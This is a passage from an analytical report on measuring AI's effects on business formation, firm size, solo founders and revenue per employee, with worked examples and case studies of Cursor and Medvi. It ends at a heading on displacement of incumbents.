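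Hui Chen (2026), in a discussion of *AI as "Co-founder"*, asks whether AI is replacing large, ambitious start-ups with small, marginal ones. Chen roughly estimates that new firms' total registered capital fell by 1.2 trillion yuan a year, though founders do not necessarily invest what they register. AI may also have led founders to register the same businesses with less capital, in which case the shift to small firms partly reflects how the study defines size.

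### From a relative gain to a national total

Even a perfect comparison would show only how much more entry rose in exposed industries than in others. Estimating AI's effect on total entry nationwide requires assuming how much it affected the least exposed industries, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

In Gallacher's figures, monthly applications in the 19 sectors rose 14%, from about 419,000 in October 2022 to 478,000 in March 2026. When larger sectors are given more weight, growth is 11.9 points higher for each additional unit of AI exposure. If AI had no effect on agriculture, the least exposed sector, this slope implies that AI raised national applications by about 24%, more than the entire increase. If AI instead had no effect on sectors with an exposure score of zero and reduced entry in those with negative scores, the same slope implies almost no change in national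 applications.

Business applications in a sector can fall even as the sector does better than others. Applications with planned wages fell less in more exposed sectors, by 10.9 points per unit of exposure, but the overall drop was so large that Gallacher's equation predicts a decline in every sector, including finance.

The Chinese figure of 6.0% also depends on the assumption that AI had no effect in the other 94% of cells. It is too low if AI encouraged entry there too, and too high if some founders who chose an AI district would otherwise have started their businesses elsewhere in the same city.

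The estimates also mostly reflect chatbots and early coding assistants, because the Chinese data and the American firm counts end in 2024 and Yan and Zhou's data end in early 2025. Only Gallacher's data extend into 2026. If AI is the cause, the gap between exposed and unexposed industries should keep widening as models improve, and it should widen first in industries whose tasks AI has only recently become able to do. There would be no reason to expect either pattern if remote work were the cause.

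## Measuring whether firms are getting smaller

The claim that firms are getting smaller may mean that new firms start with fewer employees, that existing firms are cutting staff, or that a growing share of people work in small firms. Recent studies suggest that new technology firms are starting somewhat smaller. The evidence on existing firms is mixed. Official figures on employment by firm size show a long shift towards large firms, but they barely cover the period of generative AI.

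### What each statistic measures

For new firms, the right statistic is average size at entry, meaning the average number of employees at a fixed age, such as at opening or after twelve months. Same-firm headcount tracks existing firms over time and shows whether they are shrinking. Employment shares by size class, such as the percentage of workers in firms with fewer than 20 employees or at least 500, show whether the whole size distribution is shifting.

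The average size of all firms is easy to calculate, but it mixes these changes together. Suppose an industry consists of ten translation bureaus with 30 employees each. In one case, twenty newcomers each set up a company with themselves as the only employee. In another, no firms enter, but each bureau cuts six jobs.

| Case | Average firm size | Change in same-firm headcount | Workers in firms with 20 or more employees |
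|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | | 100% |
| Twenty one-person firms open | 10.7 | 0% | 94% |
| Each bureau cuts six jobs | 24 | −20% | 100% |

The one-person firms lower the average by almost two-thirds, even though the existing bureaus are the same size as before. Cutting a fifth of the jobs at every bureau lowers it much less. The cuts don't change the size-class share because a bureau with 24 employees is still in the larger class.

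If the twenty newcomers took their income as profit instead of wages, payroll data would leave them out and the average would stay at 30. Same-firm headcount usually covers only firms that survive. If two bureaus close and the other eight keep their staff, same-firm headcount doesn't change, even though 60 jobs have gone.

### New firms

Most American employers start very small. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Firm size percentage share of gross job gains and losses*, firms with one to four employees account for 60% of the jobs added at firms that opened in the fourth quarter of 2024, so average size at entry has little room to fall. If AI lets a founder do without a first employee, the firm never appears in payroll data, which can raise the average size of the new firms that do.

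Payroll records from Gusto, which serves more than 500,000 small and medium-sized businesses, show a modest decline in the size of new firms in some sectors. Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, compared firms founded in 2023 and 2024 in two sectors where AI is especially useful: information, which includes software and media, and professional services, which includes law and accounting. Twelve months after founding, the 2024 firms had about 6% fewer employees than the 2023 firms. The difference was about 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 10% in other technology centres such as New York and Seattle, but average size did not meaningfully change elsewhere. Other industries showed no significant difference between the two years.

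An effect of AI would probably show this pattern, but a 6% decline is large for one year. By Bowen's figures, the share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. If the additional 17% of firms caused the whole decline, each would have to be about 35% smaller than it would otherwise have been (0.06 ÷ 0.17). The required effect is smaller if adoption rose faster among new technology firms than among small businesses in general.

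An increase in very small firms could also lower the average. If 100 new firms have five employees each, adding eight one-person firms lowers the average by 6%, even though the original 100 hire as before. In this example, AI may have encouraged the eight extra founders, but it has not replaced anyone's early hires. Gusto could help separate these explanations by publishing the number of new firms at each size.

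Bowen calls the 6% a lower bound, because interest rates began to fall in late 2024 and should have made hiring easier for the younger firms. But other conditions may have made it harder, and two years of data cannot show how much the size of one-year-old firms normally varies.

The difference is larger between start-ups built around AI and other start-ups of the same age. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied companies that went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, between 2020 and 2024, and US start-ups that received their first venture financing in those years. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* puts the Y Combinator sample at nearly 2,900 and the wider one at tens of thousands. AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other start-ups in the same industry and cohort, but similar valuations. Their share of engineers was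 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower.

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways in which AI can make a firm smaller. It can change how employees work, or it can become part of what the firm sells. Evidence from product descriptions and job adverts suggests that building AI into the product is a primary way for start-ups to expand without large teams. A bureau that sells finished translations needs people to check them, whereas a company that sells translation software can serve another thousand customers by buying more computing power. Part of the 25% gap may therefore exist because AI-native firms are in a different kind of business, rather than because they do the same work with fewer people.

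Selection may explain another part, because founders choose whether to build an AI-native firm. According to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, these firms' employees are more senior and especially likely to have attended elite universities and to work in Silicon Valley. Founders who can attract such people might have built small, highly valued companies even without AI.

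The similar valuations are weaker evidence of efficiency than they seem. A firm with the same valuation and 25% fewer people is worth a third more per employee, which Kim and Koning interpret as each employee creating more value. But valuations reflect investors' expectations, and enthusiasm for AI could raise them before a firm has earned anything.

A size gap between two kinds of start-up also doesn't show how much the average start-up has shrunk. If the AI-native share rose from 10% to 50% and AI caused the whole 25% gap, average size would fall by about 10%. It would not fall at all if the same founders would have built small firms anyway.

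Gupta and colleagues provide a more direct estimate by comparing markets, each defined as one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, markets with more AI exposure had 6% more start-ups, and the average start-up was 4% smaller, while total employment hardly changed. Some of the fall in size came from job cuts at start-ups founded before ChatGPT, so it was not only due to new firms starting smaller.

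### Existing firms

The largest study of headcount at firms that pay for AI finds growth. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, matched payments made through Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, with employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. Of the 21,559 US firms in the sample, 5,633 were adopters.

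They then divided adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The 1,664 heaviest spenders averaged $33.67 a month per employee and the others $2.78. The heaviest spenders had an average of 27 employees before adoption, compared with 193 for the lighter spenders and 104 for firms that never adopted.

Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted but later did. A comparison with firms that never adopted would have been misleading, because adopters were already growing faster. The median heavy spender grew by 8.9% in the year before adoption, whereas the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6% in 2024.

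On this basis, the heaviest spenders had about 10% more employees on average over the two years after adoption, and 12% more entry-level employees. Employment at lighter spenders fell by an estimated 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4% to +3%. This interval is too wide to rule out small job losses at most of the firms that adopted AI.

Selection remains a problem even with the better comparison group. A firm that has just raised money may hire people and buy AI tools in the same month, so adoption would coincide with the start of faster growth without causing it. In three of the eleven pre-adoption months that the researchers checked, the heaviest spenders already differed significantly in headcount from the comparison firms.

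The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The estimated increase in staff reaches about 32% after eighteen months. The average salary at these firms was about $126,000, or $10,500 a month, so their initial AI spending was only 0.3% of their wage bill. New funding or fast-growing demand would explain such a large increase more easily, though AI could be worth far more than it costs.

The sample also excludes any month in which a firm had fewer than five employees, so one-person firms never appear. If AI let a bureau reduce its staff from eight to four, the bureau would drop out of the data instead of counting as a decline.

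Most of the growth came from the information sector, where heavy spenders grew by about 13%. No other group of industries had a statistically significant gain. Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results count against predictions of broad job loss from AI. That conclusion is reasonable for software and media companies, but the study provides much less evidence about the rest of the economy.

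### Smaller firms that grow faster

Kim and Koning compare levels of employment, while Ramp and Revelio compare changes, so their results do not contradict each other. Suppose a firm with 27 employees begins to spend heavily on AI and grows to 30, while a rival of the same age stays at 40. The first firm has grown by 11% but is still 25% smaller than its rival.

AI can also reduce the work needed for each sale while increasing the number of sales. If a firm needs 25% fewer workers for the same sales, but sales rise by 47%, its headcount rises by 10% (0.75 × 1.47 = 1.10). This is most likely where customers respond strongly to lower prices or better products, or where a growing firm can take sales from others. If it takes sales from rivals, their employment may fall, and a study of adopters alone would miss that loss.

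Neither study establishes that AI caused the difference it reports. Founders who prefer small teams may choose AI-native products, which would exaggerate how much AI shrinks firms. AI's effect on growth would be exaggerated if firms that are about to grow buy more of it. A trial that gave free AI tools to randomly chosen firms and tracked their headcount for two years would remove both kinds of selection.

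### Solo founders

Stripe, an online payments company, runs Atlas, a service that helps people incorporate start-ups. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that 63% of the corporations formed through Atlas early in the second quarter of 2026 had a single founder, the highest share so far.

Estimates of the share of start-ups with a solo founder vary greatly by source. *Solopreneur Statistics 2026* (Grubba, 2026) cites figures from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track share ownership. These put the share at 23.7% in 2019 and 36.3% by mid-2025, but they cover only Carta's customers. A solo founder has no co-founders but may have employees, so a rise in solo founding does not by itself mean that firms are getting smaller.

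Revenue among Atlas's solo founders has become more unequal. For companies incorporated in 2025, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower than for those incorporated a year earlier, but revenue at the top decile was 19% higher. The top decile earned 61 times as much as the median, up from about 34 times four years earlier. Most of that increase came in the last year, when the lower median and higher top decile together widened the ratio by 55% (1.19 ÷ 0.77 = 1.55).

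Easier entry could explain the lower median. Suppose five founders earn $1,000, $5,000, $10,000, $40,000 and $200,000. The median is $10,000. If two hobbyists then incorporate and earn nothing, the median falls to $5,000, although none of the original five earns less. Adding weak founders would also lower the revenue needed to reach the top decile, so it cannot explain why that threshold rose. Some solo founders are therefore earning more than their predecessors did, or stronger founders are now choosing to work alone.

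AI-native products are one possible reason. Among solo start-ups incorporated in 2022 and 2023, those with AI-native products earned almost twice as much as the others by the two-year mark. Revenue at the 99th percentile was nearly the same in both groups, so a few very successful companies did not cause the difference. But people who chose AI early may have been better at spotting demand, and Carey does not separate the effect of their judgement from the effect of the technology.

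Teams still do better over time. After two years, the top decile of start-ups with several founders earned 53% more than the top decile of solo start-ups, even after Carey accounted for investor funding. Among start-ups without outside investors, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%. Kim and Kang, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, found a similar pattern among more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website that ranks new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of solo founders, but teams still dominated the top ranks. This advantage should disappear if AI can fully replace a co-founder.

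Other Stripe data cover all its customers. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) reports that businesses that started using Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year of joining than those that started in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that started in 2019. This is good evidence that the newcomers are not mostly empty companies. It is weaker evidence about new firms, because an established company that switches to Stripe also counts as a newcomer and may reach $1 million almost at once. Higher prices also make a fixed threshold easier to reach.

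The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise* cites a Stripe figure that the number of people earning more than $1 million a year from a business without employees more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The Census Bureau has not yet published 2025 data on nonemployers, so Stripe presumably estimated which businesses had no staff. Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that Stripe cannot tell whether a business has employees when it signs up.

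### How a change in counting can create a trend

Official statistics on high-earning solo businesses have a break in 2022. The Census Bureau identifies nonemployers mainly from tax returns. Its *Nonemployer Statistics Methodology* says that the bureau removes any business whose receipts exceed a cutoff for its industry, on the assumption that a business with sales that high must have employees. The bureau introduced new cutoffs with the 2022 data, the first update since 2009. Tedeschi and colleagues explain that the bureau raised the cutoffs after noticing solo businesses with substantial revenue that did not seem to be hiring, and that the published counts at higher incomes then "skyrocketed".

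Raising the cutoff could create the appearance of a boom. Suppose that in both 2021 and 2022, 800 one-person consultancies have receipts between $500,000 and $1 million, and another 200 have receipts between $1 million and $5 million. If the cutoff for inclusion rises from $1 million in 2021 to $5 million in 2022, the published count of these consultancies rises by 25%, from 800 to 1,000. The published count of those with receipts above $1 million rises from zero to 200. Both counts rise even though no new consultancy opened and none earned more.

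A chart that begins in 2022 avoids this problem, but one that compares 2023 with 2019 does not. The Census Bureau advises against treating its nonemployer data as a time series at all, because it does not revise old figures when its methods change.

The break probably had little effect on the total number of nonemployers. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) reports that the number grew 4.7% in 2022, slightly less than the 4.9% in 2021 under the old cutoffs. Businesses with very high receipts are too rare to affect the total much. Even under the new rules, only 963 of the 29.8 million nonemployers in 2022 had receipts above $5 million, and 864 of those were in finance or in arts and entertainment (Census Bureau, 2025). Only five were in professional services, which had about four million nonemployers.

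Cutoffs on receipts still limit the data. The agency allows higher receipts in industries such as investment and entertainment, where it considers large solo incomes plausible. A one-person software company with $50 million in sales might exceed its industry's cutoff, and the one-person billion-dollar company that Sam Altman has speculated about almost certainly would. Such a company would be missing from the nonemployer tables, and also from the employer tables because it has no payroll.

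Employee leasing causes the opposite error. Some companies put their whole staff on the payroll of an outside firm, which handles wages and benefits. The Census Bureau cannot reliably identify all of these companies, so a start-up with 20 leased employees may count as having none.

Nonemployers were also growing faster in number than employers long before generative AI. Between 2012 and 2023 their number grew by an average of 2.7% a year, compared with 1.1% for employers, and employers' share of all businesses fell from 24.6% to 21.6%. If the average employer had stayed the same size, this alone would have reduced the number of employees per business by 12%. The number of nonemployers rose by about 616,000 in 2023, to 30.4 million, according to the Census Bureau. Taxi and limousine services accounted for almost 122,000 of the increase. These are mostly individual drivers, so AI is unlikely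 to be the reason for that part of the growth.

### Where people work

Among firms with employees, the share of workers at larger firms has risen. In 2006, firms with at least 500 employees had 49.8% of private-sector workers, according to the federal table *Major Industries by NAICs Codes*. Smaller firms now employ 62.3 million people, or 45.9% of the total, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Releases Frequently Asked Questions About Small Businesses 2026* (2026), which leaves 54.1% for larger firms. The average employer also grew, from about 20 employees to 21.

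The newer figures came out in February 2026 but probably describe 2022. The SBA Office of Advocacy also reports that 82.3% of the country's 36.2 million small businesses, or 29.8 million, have no employees, which matches the Census Bureau's 2022 count of such businesses. If the figures do describe 2022, the shift to large firms happened almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the data cannot show whether generative AI has begun to reverse it.

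Firms have also been getting older. In a study of data from 1978 to 2019, which Edwards summarises, Census Bureau economists found that employment had become concentrated in firms more than five years old because start-ups made up a falling share of firms. This shift affected national employment and job creation more than the growth of large firms did. A lasting increase in entry could therefore move workers towards smaller firms by making the average firm younger, even if firms of each age were no smaller than before.

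Another official series shows less movement over an earlier period. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Firm size and share of employment change, 1992–2009* (2012), each size class's average share of employment was stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau use different business registers. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau did, partly because it included many more employers that provide services to elderly and disabled people. The gap substantially affects the measured size of establishments, so mixing the two sources could make it look as if sizes had shifted when they had not.

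More recent data on job growth by firm size do not point clearly in one direction. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics data, small firms lost a net 294,000 jobs in the first three quarters of 2025, while larger firms gained 36,000. In the fourth quarter, firms with fewer than 50 employees gained 194,000 jobs, those with 50 to 249 gained 138,000, and those with 250 or more gained 126,000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

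*The power of mom-and-pops* (2026), from the payroll company ADP's research arm, ADP Research, gives a very different picture of the same year. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees added 525,000 jobs in 2025, while all the others together lost 110,000. The figures differ partly because the sources use different size boundaries. ADP also appears to measure the size of each establishment instead of the whole firm, in which case a small branch of a large chain would count as a small business.

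Even a strong year for small firms would hardly change the distribution of employment. If firms with fewer than 500 employees added a million jobs while larger firms added none, their share of employment would rise by 0.4 percentage points, from 45.9% to 46.3%. At that rate, it would take about a decade to undo the shift since 2006. If AI is making firms smaller, the effect should appear in the size of new firms years before it appears in employment shares, provided that the new firms have a payroll.

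## Reading revenue per employee

News reports about small AI companies often quote revenue per employee because it takes only two numbers to calculate. For these companies it can be many times higher than productivity, since they buy much of what they sell from other firms, and people outside the payroll may do much of the remaining work.

### From revenue to value added

Suppose a software company has 25 employees and annual revenue of $100 million, or $4 million per employee. It spends $55 million on AI models and cloud computing and pays $15 million to 75 contractors, who check the output and answer customers. Subtracting both expenses leaves value added of $30 million, or $1.2 million per employee.

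That figure leaves out three-quarters of the people who do the work. If the contractors count as workers, their pay must also count as value added, because they helped produce it. Value added is then $45 million, produced by 100 workers.

| Measure | Amount | People | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | $100 million | 25 | $4 million |
| Value added per employee | $30 million | 25 | $1.2 million |
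| Value added per worker, including contractors | $45 million | 100 | $0.45 million |

The last figure assumes that everyone works full time. If the contractors work half time, they amount to 37.5 full-time workers, and value added per full-time worker is $720,000. If the employees also work 60-hour weeks, that figure falls. Start-ups rarely publish hours, so even a careful estimate can be wrong by half.

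Owning equipment also raises value added per worker. Suppose the company buys servers that replace $40 million of the computing it used to rent. The cost of the servers counts as investment, which value added doesn't subtract. Value added rises to $85 million, or $850,000 per worker, even though the same people serve the same customers. Total factor productivity would avoid this error because it counts equipment as an input.

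Outsiders can rarely do the full calculation, since private companies don't publish what they pay for models or contractors. The best substitute is often gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If those costs are mostly models and computing, revenue multiplied by gross margin gives a rough upper limit on value added, because it still includes money spent on advertising, rent and other purchases. The estimate can be too low if direct costs include the wages of the company's own support staff.

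### Timing, prices and selection

Start-ups often announce an annualised run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If monthly revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches $8.3 million in December, the run rate is $100 million, but the company has booked only about $62 million during the year. With 25 employees, revenue per employee is $4 million using the run rate and about $2.5 million using booked revenue. The number of employees should also be an average for the period the revenue covers, because a fast-growing company may have had half as many a year earlier.

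Higher prices can raise revenue per employee without any gain in output. If the invented company has little competition and raises its prices by 20% without losing customers, its revenue rises to $120 million, and its value added per worker, including contractors, rises from $450,000 to $650,000. Falling prices can offset a gain in output, so in the free-entry model, output per worker can double while revenue per worker stays the same.

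A supplier that charges less than its costs makes its customers look more productive than they are. If the $55 million of models and computing cost $80 million to provide, the company's value added at full cost would be only $20 million, or $200,000 per worker, and its suppliers would lose $25 million. Anthropic's losses grew as its quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Those losses don't prove that it sells its models for less than they cost to provide, because they could also come from training new models.

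Layoffs raise the ratio immediately. If the company dismisses five of its 25 employees, revenue per employee rises from $4 million to $5 million, because existing customers keep paying. Any harm from slower support or delayed products comes later. If the five return as contractors at the same pay, revenue per employee is still $5 million, but value added per worker is $450,000, the same as before the layoffs.

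Lists of companies with high revenue per employee include only those that succeeded. Suppose founders start 100 firms with ten people each. Five firms reach revenue of $20 million each and the other 95 earn nothing. The five appear on the list with $2 million per employee, but average revenue across all 1,000 employees is $100,000. National productivity includes the hours worked at failed firms, so a fair comparison has to count every firm founded in the same year.

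### Cursor

Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, has been one of the most prominent examples of high revenue per employee. Sacra estimates in *Cursor* that the company's run rate rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. Amplifying (2026), which tracks AI coding tools, cites Forbes for the same $4 billion and reports about 700 employees. Bao (鲍), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of the company's rise, gives the same number of employees but a run rate of $2.7 billion.

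A blog post, Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*, calculates $6.7 million per employee by dividing a run rate from early 2026 by the number of employees in November 2025. The company was hiring quickly, so the mismatch in dates inflates the result. The last row of the table estimates booked revenue from Sacra's figures, assuming that the run rate grew steadily between the dates given and that the company had 400 employees on average.

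| Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion run rate, early 2026 | 300, November 2025 | $6.7 million |
| $4 billion run rate, May 2026 | 700, June 2026 | $5.7 million |
| $2.7 billion run rate, June 2026 | 700, June 2026 | $3.9 million |
| About $1.5 billion booked, year to May 2026 | 400, assumed average | $3.7 million |

All four figures are far above those of earlier software companies. Sulat mentions that Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, had over 5,000 employees when its run rate passed $2 billion, which is at most $400,000 per employee.

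But Bao also reports that Cursor's gross margin was persistently negative, so serving its customers cost more than they paid. If most of that cost was for models and computing, Cursor's value added was close to zero or negative. At a run rate of $4 billion with 700 employees, every ten points of gross margin equal about $570,000 per employee. A margin of −10% would therefore mean value added of about −$570,000 per employee, before subtracting other purchases.

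Even a small positive margin would greatly raise Cursor's value added per employee. Suppose an older software company has revenue of $400,000 per employee and keeps 70% of it after paying suppliers, which gives value added of $280,000 per employee. Cursor could match that by keeping 5% of its revenue. Its employees might be among the most or least productive in the industry, depending on a few percentage points of margin that the company does not publish.

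The margin may have improved during 2026. Bao writes that Cursor built its own coding models, called Composer, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that developers liked their speed and low price. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had finished buying the company and that SpaceX's computing would help Cursor build models that are cheaper to run. If the company replaces rented models with computers it owns, its value added per worker will rise partly because it uses more of its own equipment.

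The estimates from the first half of 2026 are the latest available for Cursor alone. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes Cursor and also leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

These connections also make it misleading to add up the revenue of AI companies. In its early days Cursor provided 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee whose account Bao cites. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $20, Cursor pays Anthropic $18 of that to use its models, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $9 of that for computing. Together the three companies report $47 of revenue, but their value added is $2, $9 and $9 (if SpaceX buys nothing from anyone else), which adds up to the $20 the programmer paid.

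### Medvi

Medvi, which sells GLP-1 weight-loss drugs online, became famous after Erin Griffith profiled it in The New York Times on 2 April 2026 as a company heading for $1.8 billion in sales with two employees. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* attacks the profile and quotes it at length. The founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write the company's software and website, make its advertisements, answer customers and analyse the business. He paid other companies to do what he could not do himself.

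Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, its first full year. The founder hired the company's only employee, his brother, after that year. Revenue per employee for 2025 is therefore $401 million if the founder counts as an employee and undefined if he doesn't, since that would mean dividing by zero.

The company's profit gives a better idea of its value added. Net profit was 16.2% of sales, or $65 million, according to Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait*. Medvi had almost no staff to pay, so apart from any tax, it must have spent most of the other $336 million on purchases from other companies. Its value added was therefore probably not much more than $65 million, about a sixth of its sales.

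That is still an extraordinary amount for one person, but many others did the work. The founder outsourced the clinical side of the business, according to AllMind's *Entrepreneur Builds Billion-Dollar GLP-1 Telehealth Company Alone*. If half of the $336 million paid for the labour of 1,120 people at other companies, at $150,000 each, adding their $168 million to Medvi's $65 million gives $233 million, or about $208,000 per person. The true number of people is unknown, but any reasonable guess lowers the figure per person from hundreds of millions to a more ordinary amount.

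Later reports also raised doubts about how Medvi won its customers. The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising*, drawing on a Futurism investigation, describes fake doctor profiles on social media, fabricated videos and AI-generated before-and-after pictures. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* reports that allegations were piling up. If misleading advertisements brought in some of the sales, the revenue from those sales overstates what customers gained. Even honest advertising may only move customers from one seller of the same drugs to another, which raises one company's revenue without raising national output.

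The $1.8 billion is a projection for 2026 based on the company's run rate, though The Decoder wrote that the company had "reportedly hit" it. The figure is more than four times the company's actual sales in 2025. A company with a billion dollars in sales isn't necessarily worth a billion dollars, especially if it passes most of the money on to suppliers. Even so, several media outlets concluded that Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company had come true, as Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* recounts.

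AllMind reports that The New York Times verified Medvi's finances, so the sales figure is probably sound. Medvi is good evidence that one person with AI can market a product and coordinate suppliers on a scale that used to require a large staff, which fits Coase's argument about cheaper contracting. We can infer little from Medvi about whether supplying weight-loss drugs now takes less labour overall.

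### What "full exposure" means

Studies of many start-ups avoid the problem of choosing only winners. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, using employment data from July 2021 to August 2025. They used each start-up's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release to calculate its exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could do. They then applied the difference-in-differences method from the studies of business applications to individual firms. Their estimate of β, on a logarithmic scale, is −0.078, so after ChatGPT's release a start-up with an exposure of 1 had about 7.5% fewer employees (rounded to 8% in the paper) than it would have had with an exposure of 0.

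An exposure of 1, which Gupta and colleagues call "fully exposed", means that AI could do every task at the firm. Hardly any start-up is close to that. The average exposure is 31% in the paper's text but 39% in its summary table, and only a tenth of the start-ups are above 50%. The next table converts the estimates to more typical exposure levels. Its sales rows show the change in a start-up's chance of being in the top fifth.

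| Outcome | Full exposure | 39% exposure | 31% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −7.5% | −3.0% | −2.4% |
| Chance of top-fifth sales per employee | +3.3 points | +1.3 points | +1.0 points |
| Chance of top-fifth total sales | +4.4 points | +1.7 points | +1.3 points |

Before ChatGPT, 16% of the observations were in the top fifth for sales per employee. Full exposure raises that share to 19.3%, which is the 20% increase reported in the paper's introduction. The "top quartile" in the introduction should be "top fifth", the measure used in the results. At 31% exposure, the share rises only to 17%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points for the increase at full exposure.

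Total sales also rose, so lower employment alone can't explain the increase in sales per employee. Gupta and colleagues address the main weakness of the studies of business applications by comparing start-ups within the same industry and state and by controlling for how many jobs could be remote, offshore or in technology. With these controls, full exposure still lowers employment by about 6%.

The evidence on sales is weaker than the evidence on employment. Gupta and colleagues could match only 45% of the start-ups with a directory that lists sales, and more than half of the matched records show no sales. Revenue per employee also doesn't subtract spending on AI or contractors, so a start-up that replaced two employees with a subscription and a freelancer could move into the top fifth without becoming more productive.

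Investment may explain part of the gain in sales. Full exposure raised the chance of receiving venture capital by 21%, and a company with new money can spend more on advertising and sales. Gupta and colleagues attribute the funding to greater efficiency, but investors could have funded the companies out of enthusiasm for AI, before any gain in efficiency.

They also measured output directly by counting contributions to the start-ups' code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. Contributions per contributor rose by 75% at full exposure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 184%. They could match only a fifth of the start-ups with GitHub accounts. AI can also increase the number of code changes without improving the product, so the rise is better evidence that programmers used AI than that they produced more value.

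The employment effect weakens with firm age. In a wider sample of 464,877 US firms, full exposure lowered employment by about 12% at firms one to five years old and by about 4% at those six to ten years old. Employment rose by about 1% at firms more than 25 years old, although the largest of them cut jobs by about 3%. Among fully exposed start-ups, employment fell by about 19% at those whose founders had computer science degrees, compared with about 5% at others. Multiplying the start-up estimate by national employment would therefore exaggerate the effect so far.

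The way the start-ups shrank also limits what the sales figures can show. They hired at about the same rate as before, but at full exposure employees left at a rate about a quarter higher. Many of those who left moved to lower-paid jobs, and about half were out of work for around six months, according to the paper. National productivity is measured per hour worked, so it can rise while displaced workers are unemployed, even if total output does not.

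The paper's finding of 6% more start-ups is on a different scale, because it compares markets above the median exposure with those below it, although the paper sometimes calls the first group "fully exposed". Before ChatGPT, the average market, meaning one industry in one state, gained only 0.74 start-ups a quarter. A 6% rise therefore adds about one start-up per market every five or six years.

The 6% also refers to start-ups founded each quarter, while the number of active start-ups rose by only about 1%. An earlier summary of the research, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, reports an increase of about 7% in active start-ups. The April 2026 version of the paper doesn't support that figure.

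### An experiment with 515 start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* tested whether start-ups perform better when they learn where to use AI. The researchers randomly chose some of 515 high-growth start-ups to receive information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Because the choice was random, any difference in founder quality between the two groups would be due to chance.

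The informed start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the other group. Their demand for labour did not change, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

If the number of workers followed the demand for labour, revenue per worker would also have been about 1.9 times as high. Value added could have risen much less. For example, if a start-up's revenue rises from $100,000 to $190,000 while its spending on AI and other purchases rises from $10,000 to $70,000, its value added rises by a third, from $90,000 to $120,000.

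The average also hides that the largest revenue gains were at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose that in a control group of 100 firms, 90 earn $10,000 each and ten earn $200,000 each, for a total of $2.9 million. If the information does nothing for the 90 but raises the other ten to $461,000 each, total revenue is $5.5 million, or 1.9 times as much, although a typical firm has gained nothing. If the real experiment had two equal groups, the top tenth of each would contain only about 26 start-ups, so a few unusual successes could change the average considerably.

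This is still the best available evidence that AI can raise a firm's revenue without a matching rise in its demand for labour. It supports Gupta and colleagues on that point, but the two studies differ on investment. Exposed start-ups raised more money in the observational data, whereas informed start-ups in the experiment wanted less. Both findings could be true if AI makes start-ups cheaper to run and investors more eager to fund them. Otherwise, the extra funding may reflect the investment boom more than any change inside the firms.

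The experiment measured the effect of information, since firms in both groups could already use AI. The total effect of AI on these start-ups could be larger, because the control group was probably benefiting from it too. The same advice could have a smaller effect on established companies, because they find it harder to reorganise.

The gain in revenue might also shrink as the information spreads. If one translation bureau learns a better method before its rivals do, it can take their customers and double its revenue, while total spending on translation stays the same. Once every bureau uses the method, competition may push prices down until revenue per employee returns to its original level and customers get more translation for their money.

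## Measuring whether new firms displace old ones

Young firms displace incumbents by taking market share from them. By late 2026 there was little sign that AI had caused this on a large scale, even in business software, where many investors had expected it. Official data on firm age are too old to show recent changes, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys, company revenue and studies of earlier kinds of AI.

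### Four measures of displacement

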